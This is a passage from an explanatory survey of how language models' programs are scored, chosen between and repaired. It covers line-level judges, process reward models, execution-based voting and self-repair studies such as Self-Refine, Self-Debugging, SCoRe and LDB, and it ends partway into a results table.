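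OpenAI withdrew Codex before the work was finished, so Xie and colleagues used Llama-2 13B to compare the methods at similar cost. They cut the search down to three or four partial programs with two proposals each, and both methods ended with a vote:

| Benchmark | Plain vote (%) | Tokens | Search and vote (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8 | 13,900 | 46.1 | 12,600 |
| AQuA | 30.7 | 6,600 | 31.5 | 6,000 |
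| SVAMP | 71.2 | 5,900 | 74.6 | 5,000 |
| ASDiv | 66.2 | 2,700 | 67.7 | 2,500 |
| TabMWP | 43.7 | 1,900 | 49.6 | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0 | 2,700 | 70.6 | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4 | 1,200 | 74.0 | 1,200 |

On all five sets of maths problems, the search did better than the vote and used fewer tokens, which is the best evidence for the method.

The search didn't help on the last two sets, which ask commonsense questions such as whether Columbus got his funding from the rulers of Portugal, and which the model answers in prose. Xie and colleagues suggest that the chains of reasoning were too short for step-by-step judging to help. Their data suggest another reason. Codex's correctness scores were clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones in arithmetic, but hardly differed on commonsense questions, so they could do little to guide the search. The search did raise Codex's accuracy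 on StrategyQA from 73.2 to 77.2 per cent, but it used 11,600 tokens, while the single chain of thought it was compared with used about 60.

### How much the judgements add

Some of the improvement comes from searching at all, since even a search without a judge looks at many more lines than a single attempt. Xie and colleagues separated the two by running the search on GSM8K with only one part of the score:

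| Method | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| One program, no search | 72.0 |
| Search with C alone | 74.5 |
| Search with P alone | 77.1 |
| Search with both | 80.2 |

The search gained 5.1 points without any judgements, and the judgements added another 3.1. A search with P alone would also use less compute, because it wouldn't need the judge's prompts, but Xie and colleagues don't report how much it would use.

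The paper defines λ in two opposite ways. In the main formula, given above, λ is the exponent of P, so λ = 1 leaves only the generation probability. In the text reporting these results, and in a formula in the appendix, λ = 1 leaves only the correctness score. The table above follows the labels in the results, which name the part used. A reader who followed the main formula would swap the 74.5 and the 77.1 and conclude that the judgements were the better guide. The main results are not affected, because the two definitions are the same when λ is 0.5.

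C alone did worse than P alone, which is odd because Xie and colleagues also found that C was better at separating right from wrong among finished programs. This may be because a line can be correct without being useful. A line that copies Grace's weight into a second variable deserves an (A), but brings the program no closer to the answer. P may keep the search on lines that a normal solution would contain, while C removes some of the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues don't test this explanation.

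### When the model returns only text

Both parts of the score are token probabilities, so the search can't run on a model whose interface returns only text, as GPT-4's did in early 2023.

A developer could estimate C by asking for the verdict several times and counting how often the answer is (A), but the estimate is rough. If the true value is 0.8, an estimate from three tries has a standard error of 0.23, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 64 tries. With 80 candidates for each line, 64 tries per candidate would take more than 5,000 calls per line.

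A small number of tries also creates a problem for the formula. If C is really 0.3, all three verdicts will be "incorrect" about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The estimate of C is then 0, which makes the whole product 0, however good the rest of the program is. The developer would also still have no value for P.

Open-weight models don't have this limitation, because whoever runs them can read the probabilities.

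### Dropping a good program too early

Any search of this kind has to discard programs before they are finished, when a low score may be misleading. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many starting points survive in a similar search. The search used diffusion language models, which fill in a block of text several tokens at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. It worked on 16 partial solutions at once, and when their scores became very uneven, it copied the high-scoring ones and dropped others. The score was the model's confidence in the tokens it had written, so it resembled P.

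On GSM8K, the final solutions descended from an average of 5.2 of the 16 starting points with one model and 1.1 with the other. Ahmadi and colleagues then changed the rule so that low-scoring candidates survived more often. This raised the share of problems with at least one correct final candidate by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points across all twelve settings.

The search didn't always choose a correct program when the pool contained one. With the more varied pool, choosing by the model's own confidence often gave a lower score than before. Choosing by the confidence of Dream-7B, one of the models, gave a working program for 48.2 per cent of the HumanEval tasks. A separate model trained to score code picked a working program from the same candidates for 67.1 per cent.

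### Trained step scorers

Xie and colleagues' judge learns its task from five exemplars. A *process reward model* learns from thousands of labelled steps, then scores each step of a new solution. A model that scores only the finished solution is called an *outcome reward model*.

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so researchers usually generate the labels automatically. They have a model complete a partial solution several times and use the fraction of correct completions as the label, so 6 out of 8 gives 0.75. These labels are noisy, and they measure how often the model reaches a correct solution from a step, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. In the faulty program for Grace and Alex, many completions might still subtract the 2 after the odd line `alex_weight = 2`, so that line would get a high label. The line with the plus sign, two lines later, would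 get a low label.

Some trained scorers work much like the original judge. The scorer in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reads a step and predicts a token for "good" or "bad", and the probability of the "good" token is the score. Its judgements matched human-checked labels on 77 per cent of steps. But it judged the reasoning behind tests for faulty programs, so the figure may not apply to lines of code.

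Most process reward models are trained on maths. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) studies how well they carry over to programs. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* found that on coding tasks these models could get worse at choosing between programs as the number of candidates grew, which the researchers attribute partly to the maths training.

*RM-RF* (2026) describes two scorers trained on code that score individual lines, but developers used them for feedback when training a model to write code, rather than to choose between finished candidates. Most of the open code scorers that Ahmadi and colleagues found in a September 2026 search could score only complete programs. Two scored steps, but neither had a declared licence.

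Zhang, Qin and colleagues (*FunPRM*, 2026) argue that a line is too small a unit, since a long program can have hundreds. They prompt the model to divide its program into functions and score each function as one step. During training, they also adjust the noisy labels so that a scorer that learns from them better predicts whether finished programs pass their tests.

They tested the scorer on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen program was correct. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was tested on 131 problems, and the other models on 454.

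| Way of choosing | o4-mini | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 77.1 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Writer's own confidence | 77.3 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Scorer for lines | 78.1 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Scorer for whole programs | 79.4 | 35.4 | 28.4 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Scorer for functions (FunPRM) | 80.9 | 36.3 | 29.7 | 21.4 | 19.6 |

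Choosing programs by the writing model's own confidence made the results worse for three of the five models. Scoring lines improved the results for all five models, but by less than 2 points, and it beat scoring whole programs for only three of them. FunPRM did best for every model, though its lead for o4-mini was only two problems (80.9 against 79.4). Some of its advantage may come from the programs themselves, because the prompt that asks for functions changes what the model writes.

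### From line scores to a program score

To choose between finished programs, the software has to turn many line scores into one number. Xie and colleagues multiply them, Zhang and colleagues take the average, and many process reward models use the lowest score. The choice can change which program wins. Take two invented programs of ten lines:

| Program | Product | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
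| Nine lines at 0.95 and one at 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| Ten lines at 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The judge gives one line of the first program a very low score, and a single wrong line is enough to make a program fail. Yet the first program ranks higher when the line scores are multiplied or averaged. The second ranks higher only when the programs are compared by their lowest line scores.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares two of these approaches on maths, science and coding tasks. When a trained scorer with 72 billion parameters chose among eight solutions, ranking them by their lowest step score gave the right answer 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for a type of average. The average worked better for reasoning models that judged each step without special training, so the best rule seems to depend on the judge.

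The same study compares judging each step with judging the whole solution. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters chose a correct solution from eight candidates 50.3 per cent of the time when it judged each step, 51.1 per cent when it judged the whole, and 52.0 per cent when the researchers combined the two scores. Without selection, the figure was 38.2 per cent. Judging each step was useful here mainly as an addition to the simpler method of judging the whole solution.

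### Running the candidates instead

A finished program can also be tested by running it, which a judge that only reads the code doesn't do. For word problems like Grace and Alex's, each program outputs one number, and comparing these numbers is the ordinary vote. To vote on coding tasks, where the candidates are functions, the software first has to supply inputs. It can then run every candidate on the same inputs and group those that return the same outputs, even if their code looks completely different.

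CodeT, which *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses for comparison, has a model write tests with expected results. It groups the candidate programs that pass the same tests and ranks a group higher if it is larger and passes more tests. The method in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) needs no expected results, because it generates inputs automatically and groups programs by their outputs and error messages.

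Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, compared such methods with a reward model that only reads the code. They also trained a model to look for inputs on which two candidate programs give different results. Here Qwen3-30B wrote eight programs for each contest problem, and the table shows how often the chosen one was right, in per cent:

| Way of choosing | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
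|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| Reward model, reading only | 63.0 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 18.1 | 33.0 |
| CodeT | 68.5 | 72.7 | 31.6 | 21.6 | 38.6 |
| Vote on random inputs | 69.7 | 70.7 | 33.4 | 22.4 | 39.5 |
| Vote on inputs from the trained model | 73.1 | 73.6 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 43.0 |

Choosing programs by reading the code was barely better than choosing at random, while running the code helped on every benchmark. However, the reward model that read the code was a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger judge or one trained on code might have done better. The methods that ran code also had up to 512 tests or inputs per problem.

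*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) reports that good inputs matter more than the way the votes are counted. Jiang, Yi and Zhu had Gemini models write up to 100 programs for each HumanEval task and compared three ways of choosing between the programs by their behaviour. The three methods scored within 1.4 points of each other on the same inputs, while changing the inputs shifted scores by up to 11.3 points. The best inputs came from asking a model to list kinds of input first, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then to write examples of each.

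When a strong model works on easy tasks, choosing between its programs gains little. In Jiang and colleagues' main test, with 50 programs per task, taking the first program with valid syntax solved between 90.9 and 97.0 per cent of the HumanEval tasks, depending on the model. Choosing by behaviour added at most about 2 percentage points. On MBPP it sometimes did slightly worse than taking the first valid program.

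## Using the judgements to rewrite the program

Choosing between programs helps only if at least one candidate is right. Line judgements can also guide *repair*, in which the model rewrites a faulty program. But the model may mistakenly rewrite programs that were already right.

### The loop

Repair works as a loop:

1. **Judge.** The model marks the lines of the program and gives its reasons.
2. **Decide.** If every line passes, the loop stops and keeps the program.
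3. **Rewrite.** Otherwise the model receives the question, the program and the judgements, and writes a new version.
4. **Repeat.** The new version goes back to the judge, until one passes or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose the judge marks the `alex_total` line incorrect in the program that returns 627, and gives the reason that Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight, not 2 pounds more. The model then only has to change a plus sign to a minus sign, and the program returns 623. If the judge gave only the label "incorrect", the model would have to work out the fault again. If the judge had marked the last line instead, the model would be looking for a mistake in a correct addition.

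A false alarm can also lead the model to break a correct program. The correct program calculates Alex's weight as `4 * grace_weight - 2`. If the judgement includes the false claim that the 2 should be subtracted from Grace's weight before multiplying, the model may change the line to `4 * (grace_weight - 2)`, which changes the answer from 623 to 617.

### When rewriting raises the score

Whether the loop helps overall depends on five quantities. Let a be the share of programs that are right at the start. The judge flags a share d of the wrong programs, and rewriting repairs a share r of those, which adds (1 − a)·d·r to the accuracy. The judge also flags a share f of the right programs, and rewriting breaks a share b of those, which costs a·f·b. So

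change in accuracy = (1 − a)·d·r − a·f·b

Rewriting the programs that a judge flags can raise a weaker model's accuracy but lower that of a model that writes better code, because the better model has fewer wrong programs to repair and more right ones to break. Suppose the same judge flags 40 per cent of wrong programs and 10 per cent of right ones, and rewriting repairs half of the flagged wrong programs and breaks half of the flagged right ones. If 75 per cent of the programs start out right, rewriting gains 5 points and loses 3.75, so accuracy rises by 1.25 points. If 93 per cent start out right, it gains 1.4 points and loses 4.65, so accuracy falls by 3.25 points.

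Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

a* = d·r / (d·r + f·b)

Here a* is 80 per cent. If the four rates stayed the same in every round, further rounds would move the accuracy towards a* from either side. A score of 75 per cent would go to 76.3 and then 77.2, and a score of 93 per cent would go to 89.8 and then 87.3. The rates probably change, since the errors that survive the first round are the harder ones, but the formula gives no reason to expect more rounds to recover accuracy lost in the first.

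If rewriting repairs and breaks programs at the same rate (r = b), the loop helps only when d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). When 75 per cent of the programs are correct before rewriting, the judge has to flag wrong programs more than 3 times as often as right ones. At 93 per cent, it has to flag them more than 13 times as often. In Jin and Chen's 2026 study, GPT-4o with the plain prompt flagged 98 per cent of the faulty HumanEval programs and 26 per cent of the correct ones, a ratio of 3.7. With the longest prompt, it flagged every faulty program, but the ratio was only 1.4. The loop would therefore help only below about 79 per cent initial accuracy with the plain prompt, and below about 58 per cent with the longest.

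The judge in the earlier ten-line example flagged about 40 per cent of correct programs and 75 per cent of faulty ones. If 80 per cent of programs are correct at the start, and r and b are both one half, rewriting every flagged program would lower accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

### Checking programs block by block

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested such a loop on GSM8K, with solutions written as Python programs in the style of PAL. The same model writes the program, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The prompt keeps all earlier versions and comments so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

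The feedback prompt has the model go through "semantically complete blocks of the code" and check whether everything looks good, which is close to line-by-line checking. One exemplar asks for the price of one cup when twenty dozen cups cost 1,200 dollars less than half a dozen plates at 6,000 dollars each. The faulty program stores the number and price of the plates, counts the cups, and then sets the price of a cup to the price of a plate, so it returns 6,000.

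The exemplar marks the two lines about plates as correct, treating them as one block. It marks the next two lines, which count the cups and set their price, as wrong because a cup does not cost the same as a plate, and it explains what to calculate instead. The rewritten program subtracts 1,200 dollars from the total price of six plates and divides the result by 240 cups, which gives 145 dollars per cup.

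The prompt presupposes an error. The statement "There is an error in the code above" immediately follows the program, and the prompt attributes the error to a lack of understanding of the question. Madaan and colleagues also built the exemplars from two training problems that Codex had got wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was still that everything looked good in 94 per cent of cases, although the prompt and exemplars should make it a strict judge.

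About a quarter of ChatGPT's programs were wrong. Even if every program it objected to was one of these, it flagged at most 24 per cent of the wrong programs (6 out of 25.2). The loop therefore had little to work with, and the scores hardly moved:

| Model | First program (%) | After Self-Refine (%) | Self-Refine with an oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
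| GPT-4 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

A gain of 0.2 points is about three problems out of 1,319, and the margins of error are between 2 and 3.5 points. (Madaan and colleagues are inconsistent about the set-up. In an appendix, they write that the correct label decided when the loop moved on, and another table has 62.4, 75.1 and 94.5 for the same three models. The near-zero gains fit the 94 per cent figure, so they are probably the results without an oracle.)

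The loop did much better on tasks with no right or wrong answer. When the aim was to make working programs faster, it raised the share GPT-4 optimised from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent. Many programs could be faster, so a model judging speed doesn't first have to decide whether anything is wrong.

The speed task also gives some evidence on whether passing back reasons helps. ChatGPT optimised 27.5 per cent of the programs when given specific comments, 26.0 per cent with generic ones such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8 per cent with no comments. The results are in the expected order, but the differences are within the margin of error.

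Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successes and 35 failures from the maths and speed tasks. In 33 per cent of the failures, the comment put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 per cent it suggested an unsuitable fix. In only 6 per cent was the comment good but applied badly by the model. In 33 per cent of the successes, the model succeeded even though its comments were partly wrong.

### Why an oracle helps twice

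In the oracle version of Self-Refine, the model rewrites every program whose answer is wrong (d = 1) and none whose answer is right (f = 0), so the formula reduces to (1 − a)·r, which can't be negative. Using an oracle therefore eliminates both the judge's misses and the false alarms that would lead the model to rewrite right programs.

Even so, the oracle raised the scores by only 0.9 to 4.8 points. Dividing each gain by the share of programs that were wrong gives the proportion repaired, which was about 13 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and about 6 per cent for ChatGPT. This kind of oracle shows that the answer is wrong but doesn't identify the line that caused the error.

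When an oracle limits retries to the wrong answers, a higher score doesn't show that the model found its mistakes, because retrying only those answers tends to raise the score anyway.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much depends on the oracle. They had models solve GSM8K problems in prose, review the solution, and answer again in light of the review. In the oracle version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was right. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer:

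| Model | First answer (%) | One review (%) | Two reviews (%) | With an oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than the reverse. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions, so GPT-4 Turbo's loss after two reviews is just three questions, compared with 13 for GPT-4 and 51 for Llama-2.

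The wording of the review prompt explains part of the damage. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for 5 dollars, spends 75 dollars in 30 days. When prompted to "find problems" with this answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 a more neutral prompt, to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. They also tried two other wordings, but no version brought either model's GSM8K score up to that of its first answers.

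Voting over several answers would have been a better use of the calls. One review takes three calls in total, and it lowered GPT-3.5's score by 0.8 points. With a slightly different version of GPT-3.5, a vote over three answers raised the score from 76.7 to 82.5 per cent, and a vote over six raised it to 85.3 per cent.

Huang and colleagues found another way a study can overstate the value of review. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them. The feedback prompt asked which words were missing. In the original results, review raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44 to 67 per cent. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model reached 81.8 per cent without review, and reviewing lowered that to 75.1. A study of code could overstate the value of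 review in the same way, for instance if only the judge's prompt mentions units.

### Explaining every line

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models look for bugs by explaining their code line by line, as programmers sometimes do to a rubber duck. The model describes what its code does, compares this with the task, and then gives one verdict on the whole program rather than labelling each line. If the verdict is "wrong", the model rewrites the program and starts again, for up to ten rounds, although successful repairs mostly took no more than three.

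One experiment used Spider, a collection of questions about databases that the model answers by writing SQL queries. No tests are available to check the queries, but the software runs each one and shows the model the first two rows of the result. The model must then judge whether those rows answer the question.

In an exemplar, the question asks for customers who have an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first query joins the two conditions with OR. According to the explanation, this finds customers with either status, which doesn't match the question. The second query uses AND, but no single order can have both statuses, so the result is empty. The third query is correct because it finds the customers with each status separately and keeps those on both lists.

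The comparison can also reveal a missing condition, which is hard to express with a line label. Another question asks for countries where English and French are *official* languages. The model's query looked for countries with both languages, official or not. Every clause matched its explanation, but the explanation lacked the word "official". The model identified the omission and added the condition.

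On Spider, explanation raised Codex's score from 81.3 to 84.1 per cent overall and by 9 points on the hardest questions. Asking for a verdict without an explanation did not change the score. Explanation helped other models much less: GPT-3.5 went from 71.1 to 72.2 per cent, GPT-4 from 73.2 to 73.6, and the open model StarCoder from 64.7 to 64.9.

Chen and colleagues also tested Python programs, with and without running tests. For MBPP, the model sees one of the three tests for each task, and the other two stay hidden until scoring. TransCoder is a set of C++ functions to translate into Python, each with ten tests, all of which the model sees. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

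| Model and benchmark | First program | Verdict, nothing run | Explanation, nothing run | Tests run | Tests run, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
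| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 90.4 |

Unaided repair did better in these results than in those of Huang and colleagues. Without running any code, GPT-4 still gained 3.2 points on MBPP, and only Codex without explanations lost accuracy. When Codex explained the code, it gained 3.0 points instead of losing 3.8. Explanations did not help GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to be overconfident about their first programs.

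Running the tests helped more than explaining the lines. It improved every score in the table, while adding explanations to the test results changed the scores by between −0.2 and 2 points. On TransCoder, the tests work much like an oracle, because the loop revises only programs that fail a test.

Chen and colleagues compared repair with drawing more samples on Spider, using Codex. Debugging a single query did as well as choosing from 16 queries by their results, and debugging the query chosen from 8 did better than choosing from 32 without debugging. The comparison is by number of initial queries, not tokens, so it may overstate how much computation debugging saves. Each round of debugging also includes an explanation of the question, an explanation of the query and a comparison of the two, all with long exemplars.

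### Repair against a fresh start

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing failed programs with drawing fresh ones, allowing both methods the same total number of programs. The repair loop runs each program on all the tests for the task. If it fails, the model gets the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a repaired version. The alternative draws only fresh programs and runs the same tests. Both methods succeed if any program passes, so fresh attempts benefit from the tests just as much as repairs do.

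GPT-4's results on APPS, a collection of coding problems from introductory to competition level, depended on how the budget was split between first programs and repairs. Ten first programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. Having more first programs makes it more likely that one is nearly right and easy to repair. The trends were similar when Olausson and colleagues counted tokens instead of programs.

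The best gain from repair for GPT-4 on APPS was 8 per cent over the baseline. On HumanEval, the best gain was 10 per cent for Code Llama and 3 per cent for GPT-3.5. Repair seldom improves much on the baseline, probably because the problems it works well on are also ones that a fresh attempt is likely to solve.

When human programmers explained the errors in place of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. GPT-4 wrote the repaired code in both cases, so its own explanations had limited how well it repaired code.

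### Repair when the location is known

Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the exact location of the first error in each of its puzzle solutions. They cut each solution off just before the wrong step, and PaLM 2 wrote a different step and continued from there. For comparison, they also cut the solutions at random places.

The last column of this table applies the break-even formula to their figures for the true location. All values are percentages:

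| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Right answers broken, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, random location | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 68 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 87 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 13.3 | 76 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
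| Bracket sequences | 18.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 73 |

PaLM 2 fixed 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers without a description of the error. This supports Tyen and colleagues' view that finding errors is a bigger obstacle than correcting them. But cutting at a random place was 29 to 59 per cent as effective, partly because it sometimes hits the right step and partly because any cut gives the model another try.

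Knowing where a mistake is doesn't protect right answers as an answer key does, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and rewriting from that step can make the answer wrong. A model that tracked objects correctly 50 per cent of the time would still rise to 68.6 per cent, but one that started at 99 per cent would fall to 92.8. The losses are rough estimates, because four of the puzzles had only 45 right answers each. The 6.7 per cent loss for tracking objects is three solutions out of 45.

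A judge doesn't have to locate every error for this to work. Tyen and colleagues simulated less reliable judges and found that, for most puzzles, the gains on wrong answers outweighed the losses on right ones once about 60 to 70 per cent of the locations were correct. GPT-4's best overall score at finding the first wrong step was 53 per cent, below that range. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find errors in four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth, holding out each puzzle in turn. It did better than the full-sized model given examples on four of the five, but its best score was only 38 per cent.

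### Training a model to explain and repair

Models can also learn to repair code through training. For *LEDEX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected about 41,000 wrong programs from open models and had GPT-3.5 Turbo explain and try to fix each one. They fine-tuned three open models on the 13,735 cases in which the fixed program passed its tests. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for code that passed tests and for explanations similar to those that had led to successful fixes.

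The table shows the percentage of wrong programs that each model repaired across four versions of HumanEval and MBPP:

| Model | Prompted, fix only | Prompted, explain and fix | Fully trained, fix only | Fully trained, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B | 6.9 | 6.4 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.7 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 11.6 | 12.0 | 22.6 | 23.5 |

Training roughly doubled the success rate, or more than doubled it, in nearly every case. Explaining the error first made little difference before or after training. The explanations may be more useful to people. On a scale of 1 to 5, developers rated StarCoder's explanations 1.73 before training and 2.76 after it, compared with 3.21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

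The training treats an explanation as correct if the repaired program passes its tests. Madaan and colleagues' analysis suggests that this criterion is too lenient, since a model can repair a program even when the comment on it is partly wrong.

In these tests, the model rewrites only programs that have failed, so a false alarm can't lead it to break a working one. The training also improved the first attempts, raising CodeLlama 13B's pass rate on HumanEval from 37.1 to 45.5 per cent. Repair then raised the trained model's pass rate to 61.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues' main results don't compare repair with the obvious alternative, having the trained model write a second program from scratch.

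In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models for the harder case, in which nothing outside the model shows whether the first answer was right. Their prompt is a softer version of the one in *Self-Refine*. They tell the model that there *might* be an error and ask it to correct the error, "if any". On the competition problems in MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash still did much worse on its second attempt than on its first.

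Kumar and colleagues counted the answers that the second attempt fixed and broke, as percentages of all problems. These are the two terms of the formula, so the first score plus the fixed answers minus the broken ones gives the second score. They also fine-tuned the model on its own corrections in several ways:

| Training | First attempt | Fixed | Broken | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
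| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |

Without training, the model fixed about 10 per cent of its wrong answers and broke 30 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, rewriting lowers accuracy if more than 24 per cent of the original answers are right. Training on successful corrections alone made the model break slightly more right answers, since every example showed it changing its answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right nearly stopped this, but the model also made fewer corrections. In the last row, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

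Part of the problem is that the training errors soon stop resembling the model's own. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new answers. This is a reason to be cautious about any repair method tested only on ready-made errors.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, instead trains the model on answers it has just written. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while its first attempts stay close to those of the original model. In the second stage, it earns rewards for both attempts and a bonus for improving on the first. Without these measures, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

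On MATH, the untrained model lost 11.2 points between attempts. SCoRe improved this change by 15.6 points, so the trained model gained about 4.4. On HumanEval, the improvement over the untrained model was 9.1 points. Kumar and colleagues also report that, for a given number of samples, using some to correct earlier answers worked better than using them all for fresh ones. Training therefore removed the disadvantage that prompted review had in Huang and colleagues' tests.

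### Unaided repair in 2026

The newest models can do this without special prompts. In Xiang and colleagues' study of contest programs, GPT-5.5 fixed 64 per cent of its own wrong drafts and broke 7 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, rewriting raises accuracy if fewer than about 90 per cent of the drafts are right, and GPT-5.5 started at 71.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 broke a smaller share of its right drafts, but it had only 10 wrong ones to fix, so it gained nothing.

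For code, starting over is a weaker alternative to revision than it is for word problems. A second draft from GPT-5.5 would on average be no better than the first, so a developer would benefit only with a good way to choose between them.

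## Adding facts from running the program

A model that judges a program only by reading it has to work out what each line does, and its mistakes compound over a long execution. An interpreter doesn't make such mistakes, so a developer can run the program and put the variables' actual values in the model's prompt.

With its values added as comments, the faulty program for Grace and Alex looks like this:

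```
grace_weight = 125                                            # 125
alex_weight = 2                                               # 2
weight_multiplier = 4                                         # 4
alex_total = alex_weight + weight_multiplier * grace_weight   # 502
answer = grace_weight + alex_total                            # 627
```

Four times Grace's weight is 500 pounds, so 502 can't be 2 pounds less. With the values supplied, the judge doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but it still has to compare them with the question. A judge that misread the phrase as "2 pounds more" would expect 502.

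### LDB, step by step

Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, built a repair loop around such values and called it LDB, short for Large Language Model Debugger. It works like this:

1. **Run the tests.** The software runs a new program on the tests that the model is allowed to see. If the program fails one, debugging starts from that test.
2. **Split the run into basic blocks.** A *basic block* is a run of statements with one entry and one exit, which always execute together. A block inside a loop appears in the record once for every pass.
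3. **Record the variables** before and after each block.
4. **Judge.** The model reads the task, the failed test, the blocks and the values. It labels each block correct or incorrect and explains why.
5. **Rewrite.** The model writes a new program from these judgements. The loop repeats until the program passes all the visible tests, or for at most ten rounds.

The model judges all the blocks in one call. If it judged them one at a time and reread the earlier ones each time, judging ten blocks would mean reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 blocks instead of 10. When a run is long, LDB keeps only the first five and last five blocks.

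In one example, a function has to return whether a list of numbers is in ascending order, and return False if any number has more than one duplicate. GPT-3.5's program loops over the list and returns False if any number is larger than the next. Its last line returns `not any(lst.count(x) > 1 for x in lst)`, so the program also returns False for every list in which a number appears more than once, even though the task allows one duplicate.

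The list [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4] should give True, because a number that appears twice has only one duplicate, but the function returns False. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, marked the loop's blocks correct and the last block incorrect, and proposed changing `> 1` to `> 2`. The new program passed both the visible and hidden tests.

The explanation was muddled, though, because it described returning False when a number has more than one duplicate as the error and then as the requirement. Only the proposed fix was clear. The variables' values can't have helped much, since the list never changes. The more useful facts were that the loop finished without returning and that the right answer was True.

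### How much the values add

Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with two versions of the Self-Debugging method: line-by-line explanation, and a dry run in which the model works out the values itself. All three methods start from the same programs and the same failed tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model and benchmark | First program | Line-by-line explanation | Dry run | LDB |
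|---|---|---|---|---|
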